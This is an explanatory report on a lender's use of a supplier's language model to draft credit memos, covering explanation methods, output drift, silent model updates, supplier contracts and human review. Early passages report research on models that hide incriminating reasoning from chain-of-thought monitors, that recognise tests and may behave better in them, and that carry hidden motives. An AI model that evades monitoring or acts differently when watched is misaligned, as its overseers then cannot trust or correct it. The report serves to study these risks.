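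Written reasoning is still useful. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* argues that monitoring this reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. If System B's reasoning contains the sentence "the June statement is missing, so assume the same salary", a reviewer has found a real problem that the memo might not show. If the reviewer finds no problem in the reasoning, that is much weaker evidence that none exists.

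In recent models, written reasoning is becoming an even weaker explanation of the output. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what its reasoning contains and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. These findings come largely from tests that told the model to evade monitoring, and OpenAI also found Astra better behaved overall. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

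OpenAI expects models to keep getting harder to monitor. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) describes two indirect measures: how well a model solves problems without written reasoning, and how well it can control what that reasoning contains. Better basic training tends to raise the first, and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can raise the second. Both measures are imperfect, but they suggest that models become harder to monitor as they improve. An approval that relies on written reasoning could therefore become much less reliable without anyone at the lender noticing.

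### Citations to the file

A citation shows where to check a statement. If "payslip, March, page 2" appears after the salary in the memo, an officer can check the figure in seconds. For an approver, this is the most practical of the explanations because it requires no knowledge of the model.

But the page may not support the statement. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, a paper from IBM, suggests measuring support as a simple share:

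Support = supported claims / all checkable claims

Checking whether a file supports a claim takes more than matching words. If a memo includes the false claim that an account exceeded its limit, a program may match the account and both numbers to the file without detecting that the balance was below the limit. Khatchadourian offers the formula as a target for measurement and does not claim to have a reliable automatic grader.

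*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2024) tested commercial tools that search and cite legal documents on about 200 questions. The tools gave false or wrongly supported answers between 17% and 33% of the time. The models behind such tools have improved a great deal since, but the study shows that a false statement can come with a citation to a real document.

A correct citation can still be unfaithful, because a model may produce a statement for some other reason and then attach a document that agrees with it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat et al., 2024) describes an experiment designed to detect this, in which up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. This may not matter for a summary of the facts, since the officer only needs the salary to be right. It matters a great deal for a recommendation, because the lender has to know why the model made it.

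Citations also cannot reveal what a memo omits. A memo can back each of its 20 claims with a sound citation and still leave out a borrower's second mortgage.

### Attribution to parts of the file

An analyst can directly measure how much parts of the file influenced a model's response by removing them. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2024) deleted random sets of sentences from a model's source material and calculated how much less probable its original response became. They then fitted a simple formula to estimate how much each sentence mattered. To check these estimates, they removed the highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the response's probability fell. As few as 32 reruns gave useful estimates, far fewer than a full Shapley calculation would need.

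Suppose the probability that System B writes "stable" falls from 65% to 20% when the analyst removes the payslips, but only to 63% when the analyst removes the applicant's emails instead. The payslips clearly influenced the word. This test gives a more faithful explanation than the model's own account because it measures how the output changes when the evidence changes.

The method can miss evidence that appears twice. If the bank statements and payslips show the same salary, removing either may change nothing, although removing both would change the memo completely. The analyst also needs the model's probabilities, which a supplier may not provide. The method explains one chosen passage at a time, so it would suit investigating a disputed refusal better than routinely checking tens of thousands of memos.

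### Readings of internal activity

Researchers can also look inside a language model. Its activations contain a lot of information about how it calculates its output, but a person who read them directly would see only numbers.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way to translate a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, into text. Researchers start with three copies of the model. The first stays unchanged and supplies activations. They train the second to describe an activation in words, and the third to rebuild the activation from that description. If the rebuilt numbers closely match the originals, the description must have carried much of the information. This is a little like checking a translation by having someone else translate it back.

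Anthropic used the method to look for signs that Claude was treating a task as a test. The descriptions contained such signs 16% of the time in a test of destructive actions during coding, though Claude never mentioned them in its own text. The figure was 26% on a well-known set of programming problems and below 1% in real conversations. A model that can tell a test from real work might behave better in the test, so a lender's validators should make their test files look like real ones.

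In another experiment, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden motive and asked an automated auditor to find it. Even with the new method, the auditor succeeded only 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% without it.

The descriptions can also be wrong. Some mention details that were never in the text, such as a white jacket. A reader can catch those by checking the original, but cannot easily check a false description of the model's reasoning. Training rewards descriptions from which the activation can be rebuilt accurately. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, note that it does not explicitly reward faithful explanations, so a description could allow accurate rebuilding and still be false. Computation is another limit, because the method produces hundreds of tokens for every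 activation. At 300 tokens each, describing one activation for every token of a 15,000-token file would take 4.5 million tokens.

In December 2026 Lindsey reported for Anthropic's interpretability team that translating a model's internal activity into text was proving tractable. Anthropic already ran monitors based on such tools, but the tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team has moved away from trying to explain models completely and towards work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

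Some researchers are more hopeful. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that people can now understand most neurons, the small units of calculation in a network, even in very large models. An early check of Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized language model, suggested that roughly 90% of its neurons had one main function. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, calls the work important but does not think it means interpretability will soon be solved. Even if Cammarata is right, knowing what each neuron responds to is not enough to explain why a particular memo left out a mortgage.

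For now, even if these methods worked perfectly, the lender could not use them on System B unless its supplier gave it access to the model's activations. Anthropic has released its translation tools for several open models, which a firm can run on its own computers.

### Why the same file can produce different memos

At any temperature above zero, the software draws each token at random, so two runs on the same file will usually differ. The memo often varies between runs even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most probable token and the output should be identical.

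Because of rounding, a memo's wording can depend on how many other customers are using the supplier's service at the time. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. In a common 32-bit format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. The supplier's computers process many customers' requests together in batches, and the batch size can change the order of addition. If two words have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the memo then follows from that word.

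Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, cite a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which one large model gave 80 different answers to 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero. They ran their own tests on three financial tasks: answering questions about banks' annual filings, drafting client messages and writing database queries. Across 480 runs, two small models gave identical output every time at temperature zero, while the largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, did so only 12.5% of the time.

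That figure is less alarming than it looks. It rests on 16 runs, so the true rate could be anywhere from 3.5% to 36%, and a single changed comma counted as a difference. Output varied much less for database queries than for answers to questions about filings. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), a separate study of general prompts, found that at temperature zero GPT-4o-mini's output differed about a quarter of the time and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B's less than a tenth.

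For a lender, a different decision matters more than different wording. Khatchadourian's later study examined 2,957 runs of agents on two invented workloads. In one, the agents sorted alerts about suspicious transactions, and in the other they dealt with faulty data. These are some of the results:

| Model and task | Runs per case | Same decision in every run | Same sequence of tools in every run |
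|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, alerts | 8 | 100% of cases | 100% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, alerts | 8 | 86% | 92% |
| Gemini Flash, alerts | 3 | 68% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, alerts | 3 | 82% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, faulty data | 3 | 84% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4, faulty data | 3 | 64% | 20% |

The Claude models ran at their supplier's default temperature, so they had more room to vary. All the models are older than those a bank would probably choose today. The models with three runs also had an easier test. If a model gives one decision 90% of the time and another 10%, three runs will all agree in 73% of cases (0.9³ + 0.1³), but eight runs will all agree in only 43%.

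A model can make the same decision each time it is run but act differently. In one faulty-data case, Claude Sonnet 4 quarantined a record with a negative price in all three runs, but called the tool for escalating the case to a person in only one. An approver who compared only the decisions would have missed this difference.

A firm that runs the model itself can remove most of the variation. *Who Should Be on the Panel?* (2026), a paper on AI trading agents, used software that keeps results independent of the batch. Identical prompts gave identical replies in over 99.8% of calls, even weeks apart. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) cites a study in which rerunning a model with fixed settings reproduced more than 98% of tokens. At 98%, a 700-token memo could still differ in 14 tokens, possibly including an important word such as "irregular".

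A repeatable memo is easier to investigate, but repeating an answer does not explain it. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, found that on real credit applications a system could be perfectly reproducible but no longer able to tell cases apart. For example, a system that refused every applicant would pass any consistency test.

### Fabricated statements

Suppose the April payslip is missing from a file. March and May both show a salary of £2,850, and System B's memo gives the same figure for April, but the applicant was on unpaid leave that month. Without an April figure, the model still had to produce a next token, and £2,850 fitted the pattern.

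The habit comes partly from how developers train and score models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) points out that most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 points on average, while one that answers "I don't know" scores zero. Developers who select models by their scores will therefore tend to select those that guess.

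Anthropic's 2025 research found part of the mechanism in Claude. Inc. Russia reports that a process inside the model makes it decline, by default, to answer when it lacks enough information, and that this process switches off when the model recognises something as known. When the researchers triggered that recognition for something unfamiliar, Claude invented an answer. A familiar-looking file might have a similar effect on System B, though nobody has shown this for loan files.

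Fluency makes such errors hard to see. People often write vaguely or hesitantly about things they do not know, and an experienced loan officer learns to notice this. A language model produces the invented April salary by the same process as the real March one, so both sentences read equally well. The model also bases the invented figure on the pattern of the figures around it, so an officer who checks only figures that look odd will miss it.

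### Testing a stated reason

Now suppose the lender lets System B end its memos with a recommendation. One memo recommends a loan and gives "stable income" as the reason. In an email in the file, the applicant apologises for replying late because of a tennis match. When the validators change only "tennis" to "darts" and run the file again, the memo recommends refusal.

One changed result proves little, because the recommendation might have varied anyway, so the validators run each version 20 times. The memo recommends the loan in 18 of the runs with tennis and 7 of the runs with darts. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in fewer than one in a thousand such experiments. If the validators had tried hundreds of details and reported only this one, they would need to repeat the test with fresh runs before believing the result.

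The approver may conclude that "stable income" is an incomplete explanation. The income was the same in both versions, so it cannot explain why the recommendations differed. Income may still have mattered, and the validators can test this by making the salary irregular. If the recommendations change, the memo gave a real reason but omitted another.

This applicant may have been close to the line, where almost any change could alter the recommendation, so the approver should not conclude that System B marks down every darts player. The validators should make the same change in, say, 200 files. If the usual recommendation changes in two of them, both borderline, the lender has a minor instability problem. If it changes in 40, always against the darts players, the model may be treating the sport as a sign of social class, and the lender has a fairness problem that would not have appeared in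 any memo.

The lender should check "stable income", or any other reason given in a memo, before copying it into a letter to a customer, because US law requires the reasons for a refusal to be accurate. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has named mortgage assessment as a use in which the opacity of these models is a legal obstacle. The committee could reasonably let System B summarise files with citations but not make recommendations. An officer can check a summary against the documents, but no document can confirm the system's reason for a recommendation. A summary can still influence the officer through what it includes, so the validators should also look for changes in what it includes.

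### Are people any better?

People also give false reasons for their decisions. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned the position of the stockings, and nearly all denied that it could have affected their choice.

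Irrelevant details influence professionals too. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements in two US cities with invented CVs, some with names common among White Americans and some with names common among Black Americans. The first group received about 50% more calls from employers, few of whom would have given the name as their reason. A loan officer might well prefer tennis players without knowing it. The lender would be inconsistent if it rejected System B because its reasons are unfaithful but accepted an officer's reasons without testing them.

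This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that only machines are opaque, but it doesn't show that System B is safe to use. System B would apply the same prejudice to every file it reads, while the lender's loan officers, of whom there are about ten, have different prejudices, so an applicant who is unlucky with one might do better with another.

However, the lender can test System B far more thoroughly than it can test its officers. In an afternoon, the validators can give System B the same file 20 times with one word changed, which wouldn't work with an officer, who would remember the file. The validators will learn more from the result than from any reason the officer or the model might give.

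## What does an approval cover when the model changes or belongs to a supplier?

The validators' tests describe System B, the language model the lender uses, as it was when they ran them, but the credit risk committee relies on those tests for months. This works well enough for System A, the credit score, because the lender owns the code and the same facts give the same score until someone at the lender changes something. System B belongs to a supplier, who can change it overnight. Its purpose can also change while the model stays the same.

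### How a purpose drifts

Suppose the committee has approved System B to write memos that summarise loan files with citations, but not to make recommendations. In March a team leader finds the memos too neutral and adds a line to the prompt, the standing instructions sent to the model with every file. The memos now end with the main points for and against lending. In May the team leader's prompt gets another line, which tells the model to put those points in order of importance. By July the memos end with sentences such as "Overall, the case for lending is weak". Each edit takes a minute, and nobody applies for approval because nobody thinks of the edited version as a new system.

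People can also put System A's scores to a new use, but someone usually has to connect them to another system first. A language model can already write recommendations, so someone can start using it that way just by wording a request differently.

The OCC's examiner framework uses a written purpose to test for this kind of drift. According to Mayer Brown, it says that a use approved for internal research may need another review before it becomes "customer-facing or decision-relevant". The lender could write its limit as "no memo states or implies whether to lend", and a program could search every memo for words such as "recommend". That search cannot detect an officer who has stopped opening the documents and decides from the summary alone, so the lender would also have to track how often officers follow the citations.

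### What can change besides the model

System B's behaviour also depends on its prompt, the documents it receives, any tools it can use, its settings, and the computers that run it. The lender controls some of these and the supplier controls others.

*AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing business AI, calls a prompt a "behavioural specification" that a new model may interpret differently from the old one. It also notes that one request often passes through several model calls, such as a safety check, a search, a draft and a formatting step. If five steps each work 99% of the time, all five work about 95% of the time, and a new model can disrupt any of them.

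A supplier can make a product worse without changing the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its programming tool and related products in March and April 2026. Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that made the tool lose its earlier reasoning, and added an instruction to keep answers short. Weeks of internal testing found no problem with that instruction, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. Customers who accessed the models directly were unaffected. A bank that had bought the finished product would have received all three changes under the same model names.

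Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains how faults in the company's computer systems degraded several models for direct customers in 2025, although the models' version names stayed the same. One fault sent some requests to the wrong servers, affecting 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour. Another could remove the most probable next word from the model's options. In the earlier example, System B had a 65% probability of describing an applicant's income as "stable" and a 5% probability of describing it as "irregular". If this fault removed "stable", the probability of "irregular" would rise to about 15%.

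### What suppliers disclose

A large model supplier usually publishes the broad types of data it used, scores on public tests, some safety test results, and the dates when it will retire old versions. It usually withholds the full list of training sources, the details of later training and most changes to its computers. It has probably never tested the model on credit memos like the lender's. Some of this secrecy protects trade secrets or security, but it prevents the lender from checking whether, for example, the model learned from its training data to associate certain postcodes with default. The average transparency score that Stanford researchers gave AI companies fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025.

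Suppliers also make unannounced changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap way to detect them. The researchers sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 model services from ten providers, over more than four months, and recorded the probabilities of the first token of each reply. These probabilities vary a little even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compared each day's averages with the next day's and counted a change only when the gap was far outside the normal range.

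Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes at seven providers, or 0.86 per service per year. A lender with a 12-month approval might therefore expect about one unannounced change before the approval expires. The rate varied widely, from 2.2 a year at Fireworks to none at OpenAI. However, OpenAI's services were observed for a total of only 6.9 years, which is too short to rule out a true rate of around 0.4 a year. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware, and some of the changes may have been harmless. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details.

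### A silent update to System B

The board's report for July to September mentioned that the supplier had installed a new version of System B on 2 September. Suppose the lender's software requested the model by a general name that always points to the latest version. The new version scored better on the supplier's tests and followed instructions more strictly, including one in the lender's prompt to keep memos under 500 words. The old version had often exceeded that limit for joint applications. The new one stayed within it by leaving out some of the second applicant's debts.

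Hardly anyone could have noticed the new version. The IT department tracked response times and error messages, which were normal. Loan officers found the memos tidier, and applicants never saw them. An engineer eventually saw the new version's name on the September bill but could not tell what it meant for lending.

The lender's quarterly sample of 200 drafts contained five with an important omission. Suppose one was among the 133 drafts from before the update and four were among the 67 from after it. If the update had made no difference, at least four of the five would fall in the later group by chance about one time in 22, which is suspicious but not conclusive. By 8 October, when the system's owner received September's figures, the new version had drafted about 17,000 memos. At the later sample's error rate of 6%, roughly 1,000 of them would have an important omission, but the true number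 could be very different because that rate is based on only four errors.

The committee's approval still covers the purpose, which has not changed, but its evidence came from a version that the lender no longer uses. If the approval mentions only "the supplier's language model", System B is still formally approved on the basis of tests of the old version. A better approval would specify the version, prompt and settings, and permit a new version only after it passes the same tests. Under that wording, the approval would have stopped covering System B on 2 September, even if nobody noticed the change. The lender would then have to recheck refusals since that date, starting with joint applications.

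Going back to the old version may cause new problems or be impossible. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), a study of models that judge search results, found that when a new version is a real improvement, reverting can worsen more cases than the upgrade did. *When the Model Retires* (2026) studied open-source applications whose models had been retired, and found that in four out of five cases the developers switched only after the old model had stopped responding. Banks are probably better organised than volunteer developers, but the less notice a provider gave, the more often developers switched late.

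### Which changes need a new approval?

The law firm commentary in Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that the OCC recognises that validating a system once may not be enough if updates, prompts or suppliers' modifications can change its behaviour. Yet a committee that reconsidered every edit would do nothing else. The lender can sort changes by what they could do to an applicant, however small they look to an engineer:

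| Change to System B | What the lender does |
|---|---|
| Spelling correction on the officers' screen | Records it |
| New prompt wording or settings, with the same purpose | Reruns a fixed set of test files before use |
| New model version or new method of selecting documents | Reruns the files, and validators examine every new failure |
| New type of document, such as brokers' notes | Validators test it, then the committee decides |
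| New purpose, tool or permission | The committee treats it as a new use case |
| Change in behaviour that nobody can explain | The owner restricts use until System B passes the tests again |

If the tests find an error rate above the approved limit, the change also goes to the committee.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a similar fixed set of test cases, rerun automatically whenever the model, the prompt templates, the retrieval method or a large part of the document collection changes. The tests check for new factual errors and other breaches but do not require identical wording.

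The lender needs to check individual files as well as the average result. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found that an update can raise average accuracy and still cause errors in cases the old version got right. Suppose the lender has 400 old files with known facts. The old version leaves out an important fact in eight of them, and the new version does so in six. If only two files are on both lists, the new version fails on four that the old one handled correctly. If three of those four are joint applications, the average has hidden a serious problem. The study also found that no single signal, such as the model's confidence, worked across all tasks for predicting which cases would go wrong, so the lender has to run the old files through the new version to find them.

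Small changes can also add up. Suppose the lender accepts any change that raises the omission rate by no more than 0.3 percentage points. Ten such changes could each pass and together raise the rate from 1% to 4%, double the board's limit. So the lender should compare each new version with the one the committee approved, as well as with last month's.

Scoring 400 memos by hand at ten minutes each takes 67 hours, so the lender should release its prompt edits together once a month. It cannot schedule the supplier's changes this way. *AI Assurance* puts the life of a model version at 12 to 18 months, so the lender should budget for a full retest about once a year even if nothing else changes.

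*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests using a few "canary" cases to detect shifts in behaviour when a model changes without notice. A failure may only be random variation, so it should prompt a closer look. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a small manual study, database code from one model version passed every test one day and failed one test the next day. The paper gives a silent change at the supplier as a possible explanation, but a single failure cannot show that.

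### AI that escapes the inventory

These rules only help with systems that the lender knows about. Three kinds of AI easily escape its inventory.

One case is AI inside other software. The National Law Review notes that a bank's existing vendors may add AI functions, change the underlying models or deploy agents that interact with the bank's systems, without a matching change to the contract.

The lender may also depend on AI that belongs to a supplier's supplier. For example, it might buy document-reading software from a small company that rents its model from a large one. The lender has no contract with the large company and may not know its name. If the large company also supplies System B, a single fault could corrupt both the reading of payslips and the memo based on them, even though the inventory lists two separate suppliers. Members of the Artificial Intelligence Consortium (2026),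 a forum that the Bank of England and the FCA co-chair, were working with an industry group to make these supply chains more transparent. They also discussed how little control firms have over suppliers' updates, which often come at short notice.

Staff also use tools that nobody approved. A loan officer who finds System B slow may paste a bank statement into a chatbot on a personal phone. In a 2024 survey by Microsoft and LinkedIn, 78% of people who used AI at work said they brought their own tools. The survey covered all industries, and Microsoft sells the approved alternative, so the figure is only a rough guide to banks. A ban alone is unlikely to work. JPMorgan Chase paid US regulators $200 million in 2021 because its staff, including some of the managers meant to prevent it, had discussed business on personal phones and messaging apps without keeping records. Providing an approved tool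 that is nearly as convenient would probably reduce unapproved use more than a ban would.

There is little good evidence on how much AI is missing from inventories. APRA found embedded AI and unapproved staff use of AI among large firms but did not count the cases. FTI Consulting's *Banking's AI Rulebook* claims that many organisations do not know how they use AI, but the consultancy gives no figures and sells help with the problem.

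A firm can make its own estimate of unrecorded uses by searching in two ways. Suppose a review of contracts finds 12 at the lender and a check of network traffic finds 10, with 6 on both lists. The contract review found 6 of the 10 uses identified from the traffic, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all unrecorded uses, there are 12 / 0.6 = 20. The two searches found 16 between them, so about four are missing. This assumes that the searches are independent, and neither would find the chatbot on the officer's phone.

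### Why the firm stays accountable

The lender is responsible for a change to the model even if its supplier hid it. The lender chose the model and has to answer for that choice, as a manager who picks an opaque system does. This may seem harsh, but the applicant has probably never heard of the supplier.

MAS expects firms, by October 2028, to get adequate assurance from their suppliers and to add their own controls where that assurance falls short, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *金管局发布AI风险管理指引 机构用第三方AI须担主责* (2026). Mondaq reports that MAS's draft was more specific, describing the extra work as tests on the firm's own data for its own use. Such tests are sensible because the lender can run them on System B's memos without the supplier's help.

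Testing cannot give the lender advance warning of a change, or time to move elsewhere. For those it needs a contract:

| Term | What it gives the lender | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Version pinning | The same named version until an agreed date | The supplier can still change the computers that run it |
| Notice of change | Time to rerun the tests | The supplier may not regard a new safety filter as a change |
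| Audit rights | Access to records and controls | Few lenders have staff who could assess a large model |
| Incident reports | Early warning of faults | The supplier has to notice the fault first |
| Exit | Time and help to move to another system | Of little use without a tested replacement |

Mayer Brown suggests writing the system's purpose into the contract as well, with limits the parties can test and thresholds at which an agent must stop and ask a person. The contract should also define a change by its effects. For example, it could require notice of anything the supplier expects to alter the model's output, including changes to hidden instructions.

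A supplier can report only the faults it has discovered. The first of Anthropic's faults in 2025 began on 5 August, but Anthropic did not start investigating until late that month. In September, it told customers on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the causes. A clause requiring a report within 24 hours of discovery would not have helped in mid-August, because Anthropic had not yet discovered anything.

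A firm needs a way to stop using a supplier's model even when the supplier has done nothing wrong. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to take a leading AI model offline, as Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026) recounts. Teys and Gordon (2026), in *APRA's AI letter*, suggest that firms ask whether they could return to manual work within 48 hours with their existing staff and written procedures.

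The lender would probably fail. System B drafts about 660 memos a working day. If an officer needs 15 extra minutes to read a file without a memo, the extra work comes to 165 hours a day, which would take about 22 more people. The lender needs a second model that its validators have already tested, or a plan to accept fewer applications for a while.

### Can a bank bargain with a model provider?

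All of these terms require the supplier's agreement. Teys and Gordon often hear from clients that the major language model providers will not negotiate them. The OCC has observed that consolidation among essential suppliers, including those of AI tools, can weaken community banks' negotiating power and leave them with burdensome contracts. Even willing suppliers may not be ready for Canada's new guideline on model risk, which takes effect in May 2027. Mondaq's *OSFI E-23 Guideline And Its Impact On Financial Institutions* reports that many suppliers have not yet developed the processes or contract terms to support it.

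The lender cannot bargain with the supplier on equal terms, and a rule that assumes it can will lead to many requests that suppliers refuse. But the lender can still decide what to use the model for. If the supplier won't give notice of changes, the lender can keep System B away from loan files and use it to draft meeting notes instead. Teys and Gordon recommend that firms write down what they cannot see and why they accept the remaining risk. This record is useful only if firms sometimes decide not to accept the risk.

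The lender could also download an open-weight model, which anyone can copy, and run it on its own computers, keeping the same version for as long as it liked. Renting an open-weight model from a hosting company would not give it the same control, since 34 of the 37 changes that Chauvin and colleagues detected were in open-weight models. Running a model takes specialist staff, and the best open models are some months behind the best closed ones, but a slightly older model that stays the same may be the better choice for summarising payslips.

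Banks can do better by pooling their audits of suppliers, as a group of European banks and insurers has already done with cloud companies. This spares each member the cost of a separate inspection. DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, can also help because it requires contracts for critical services to include audit rights and exit plans. A supplier can easily refuse these terms to one small lender, but it would lose the whole EU market if it refused them to everyone there.

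### Sharing responsibility and supervising suppliers

In June 2024 Michael Hsu, then acting head of the OCC, called for "shared responsibility" between the companies that provide AI and those that use it, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Hsu* (2024). He based the idea on cloud computing, where the customer and the provider divide operations, maintenance and security depending on the level of service.

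The comparison with cloud services only partly works. When thieves steal data from a cloud service, investigators can often find out whether the provider left a system unsecured or the customer chose a weak password. The cause is harder to establish when System B leaves out a debt, because it may be the new model, the lender's 500-word limit or the combination of the two. Dividing responsibility by cause would lead to long arguments while the applicant waits.

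It would be easier to divide duties. The supplier would be responsible for keeping versions stable, announcing changes and reporting faults, and the lender for how it uses the model, how it tests it and what it decides. The applicant would still claim against the lender, which could then recover its costs from the supplier if the supplier had failed in its duties.

A supplier has little reason to accept such duties unless someone can enforce them, which is the case for supervising suppliers directly. One inspection could also replace hundreds of questionnaires from banks. Supervisors have begun to move in this direction:

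- APRA plans to engage directly with AI suppliers.
- The EU used its powers under DORA to name 19 critical technology suppliers in November 2025. They included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no company that mainly develops language models.
- The UK has had a similar regime since January 2025, but the Treasury Committee complained a year later that the government had not yet named anyone under it.
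- In the United States, ABA Banking Journal reported in December 2026 that the OCC wanted Congress to affirm the banking agencies' power to take enforcement action against core providers, which run banks' main systems.

Banks might treat a supervised supplier's model as an approved one. A supervisor could confirm that the supplier gives notice of new versions, but could not know that a particular lender's prompt makes the latest version drop the second applicant's debts. The lender would still have to run its 400 files to find that out. Financial supervisors also have few specialists in language models, and finance is only one of the industries these suppliers serve. Direct supervision would be most useful for stability, notice and incident reports, which a single bank cannot negotiate or verify.

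## Can human review make up for a missing explanation?

The lender often cannot tell why System B, its language model, wrote a particular credit memo. A common proposal is to have a person approve each output before anyone acts on it. The credit risk committee could then approve a model it does not understand, because loan officers would catch the model's mistakes.

Human review works best when an officer can check a memo against another source. An officer with the payslip, for example, can correct a wrong salary without knowing anything about language models. Faults in the model's reasons are much harder to catch this way. If System B marks down darts players, each memo can still look sensible, so officers could carefully review and approve a thousand memos without noticing the pattern.

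Firms may also favour human review because it protects them. UK data protection law gives people extra safeguards when a significant decision about them has no "meaningful human involvement", but leaves that phrase largely undefined. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) warns that this gives firms an incentive to add a token reviewer to avoid accountability.

### What makes a reviewer more than a signature?

According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026), the OCC's examiner framework suggests that reviewers may need expertise, information, capacity, and enough authority to refuse, change or stop a system's planned action. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* adds that a process amounting to little more than clicking a button may not provide meaningful oversight.

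The lender's loan officers know lending, but probably not the particular ways System B fails. The lender could train them on System B's own past mistakes, such as the joint applications in which the second applicant's debts disappeared.

An officer who receives only the memo does not have enough information, because the officer cannot see from it what was left out. The officer also needs the original documents and a reason to open them.

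Every officer formally has the authority to reject a memo. But if managers count completed files, and officers must justify each rejection but not each approval, most officers will learn to approve. The lender should make approving and rejecting equally easy, and check whether officers who reject more memos get worse performance appraisals.

Capacity depends on how many memos there are and how long each one takes.

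### How many errors get past the reviewers?

For simplicity, suppose System B drafts a memo for all 200,000 applications a year, including those that System A, the credit score, now refuses automatically. Over 250 working days, that is 800 memos a day. At six minutes each, reviewing them would take 80 hours a day and occupy about eleven people full-time, but the lender has about ten loan officers.

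If 2% of the memos contain a material error, 4,000 a year are flawed. Reviewers who catch 70% of these find 2,800 and miss 1,200, or nearly five every working day. All these figures are illustrative. The next table shows what happens if the reviewers are less accurate, or if they read only a quarter of the memos. The second case assumes that the lender can identify the riskiest quarter, such as joint applications, and that this quarter contains 60% of the errors.

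| What officers review | Hours a day | Share of errors caught in the memos they read | Flawed memos that pass in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every memo, six minutes each | 80 | 70% | 1,200 |
| Every memo, six minutes each | 80 | 30% | 2,800 |
| A random quarter, six minutes each | 20 | 70% | 3,300 |
| The riskiest quarter, six minutes each | 20 | 70% | 2,320 |
| The riskiest quarter, 24 minutes each | 80 | 90% | 1,840 |

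In the same 80 hours, the lender can review everything quickly or the riskiest quarter slowly. The riskiest quarter contains 60% of the errors, and slow review catches 90% of those, or 54% of the total. Slow review is therefore the better choice only if quick review catches less than 54% of all errors.

Quick reviewers may well catch fewer than 70% of flawed memos. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues, who planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. The reviewing physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors, and missed omissions about as often as false statements. At that rate, between 2,700 and 3,000 flawed memos a year would get past the lender's officers. This is only a rough guide because messages to patients differ from credit memos, but it suggests that the lender should measure its catch rate before relying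 on the 70% figure.

Reviewers also find it hard to stay alert for rare errors. An officer who reads 75 memos a day will see one or two bad ones, and could approve everything and still be right 98% of the time.

A better model can make human review worse. Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that people have less reason to stay attentive as AI improves, so a good system with a bored reviewer may do worse than a mediocre system with an alert one. In the paper's experiment, 181 professional recruiters reviewed 44 CVs, and those with the better AI judged the applicants less accurately. If a new version of System B halved the error rate to 1% but officers caught only 40% of flawed memos instead of 70%, 1,200 flawed memos would still pass each year.

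### Can people tell good advice from bad?

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) describes an experiment in which 306 people each judged ten loan applications. Participants saw eleven facts about an applicant, such as income and credit history, and decided whether the applicant was creditworthy. They then saw an AI's prediction, which was right 70% of the time, and could change their answer. One group got no explanation of the prediction. The other groups could explore explanations on a dashboard or by chatting with a program.

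| Help with the prediction | Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | Switched from a wrong answer when the AI was right | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 35% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 29% | 50% | 65% |
| Scripted chat | 23% | 60% | 67% |
| Scripted chat about the user's own criteria | 26% | 52% | 64% |
| Chat with GPT-4 | 11% | 48% | 63% |

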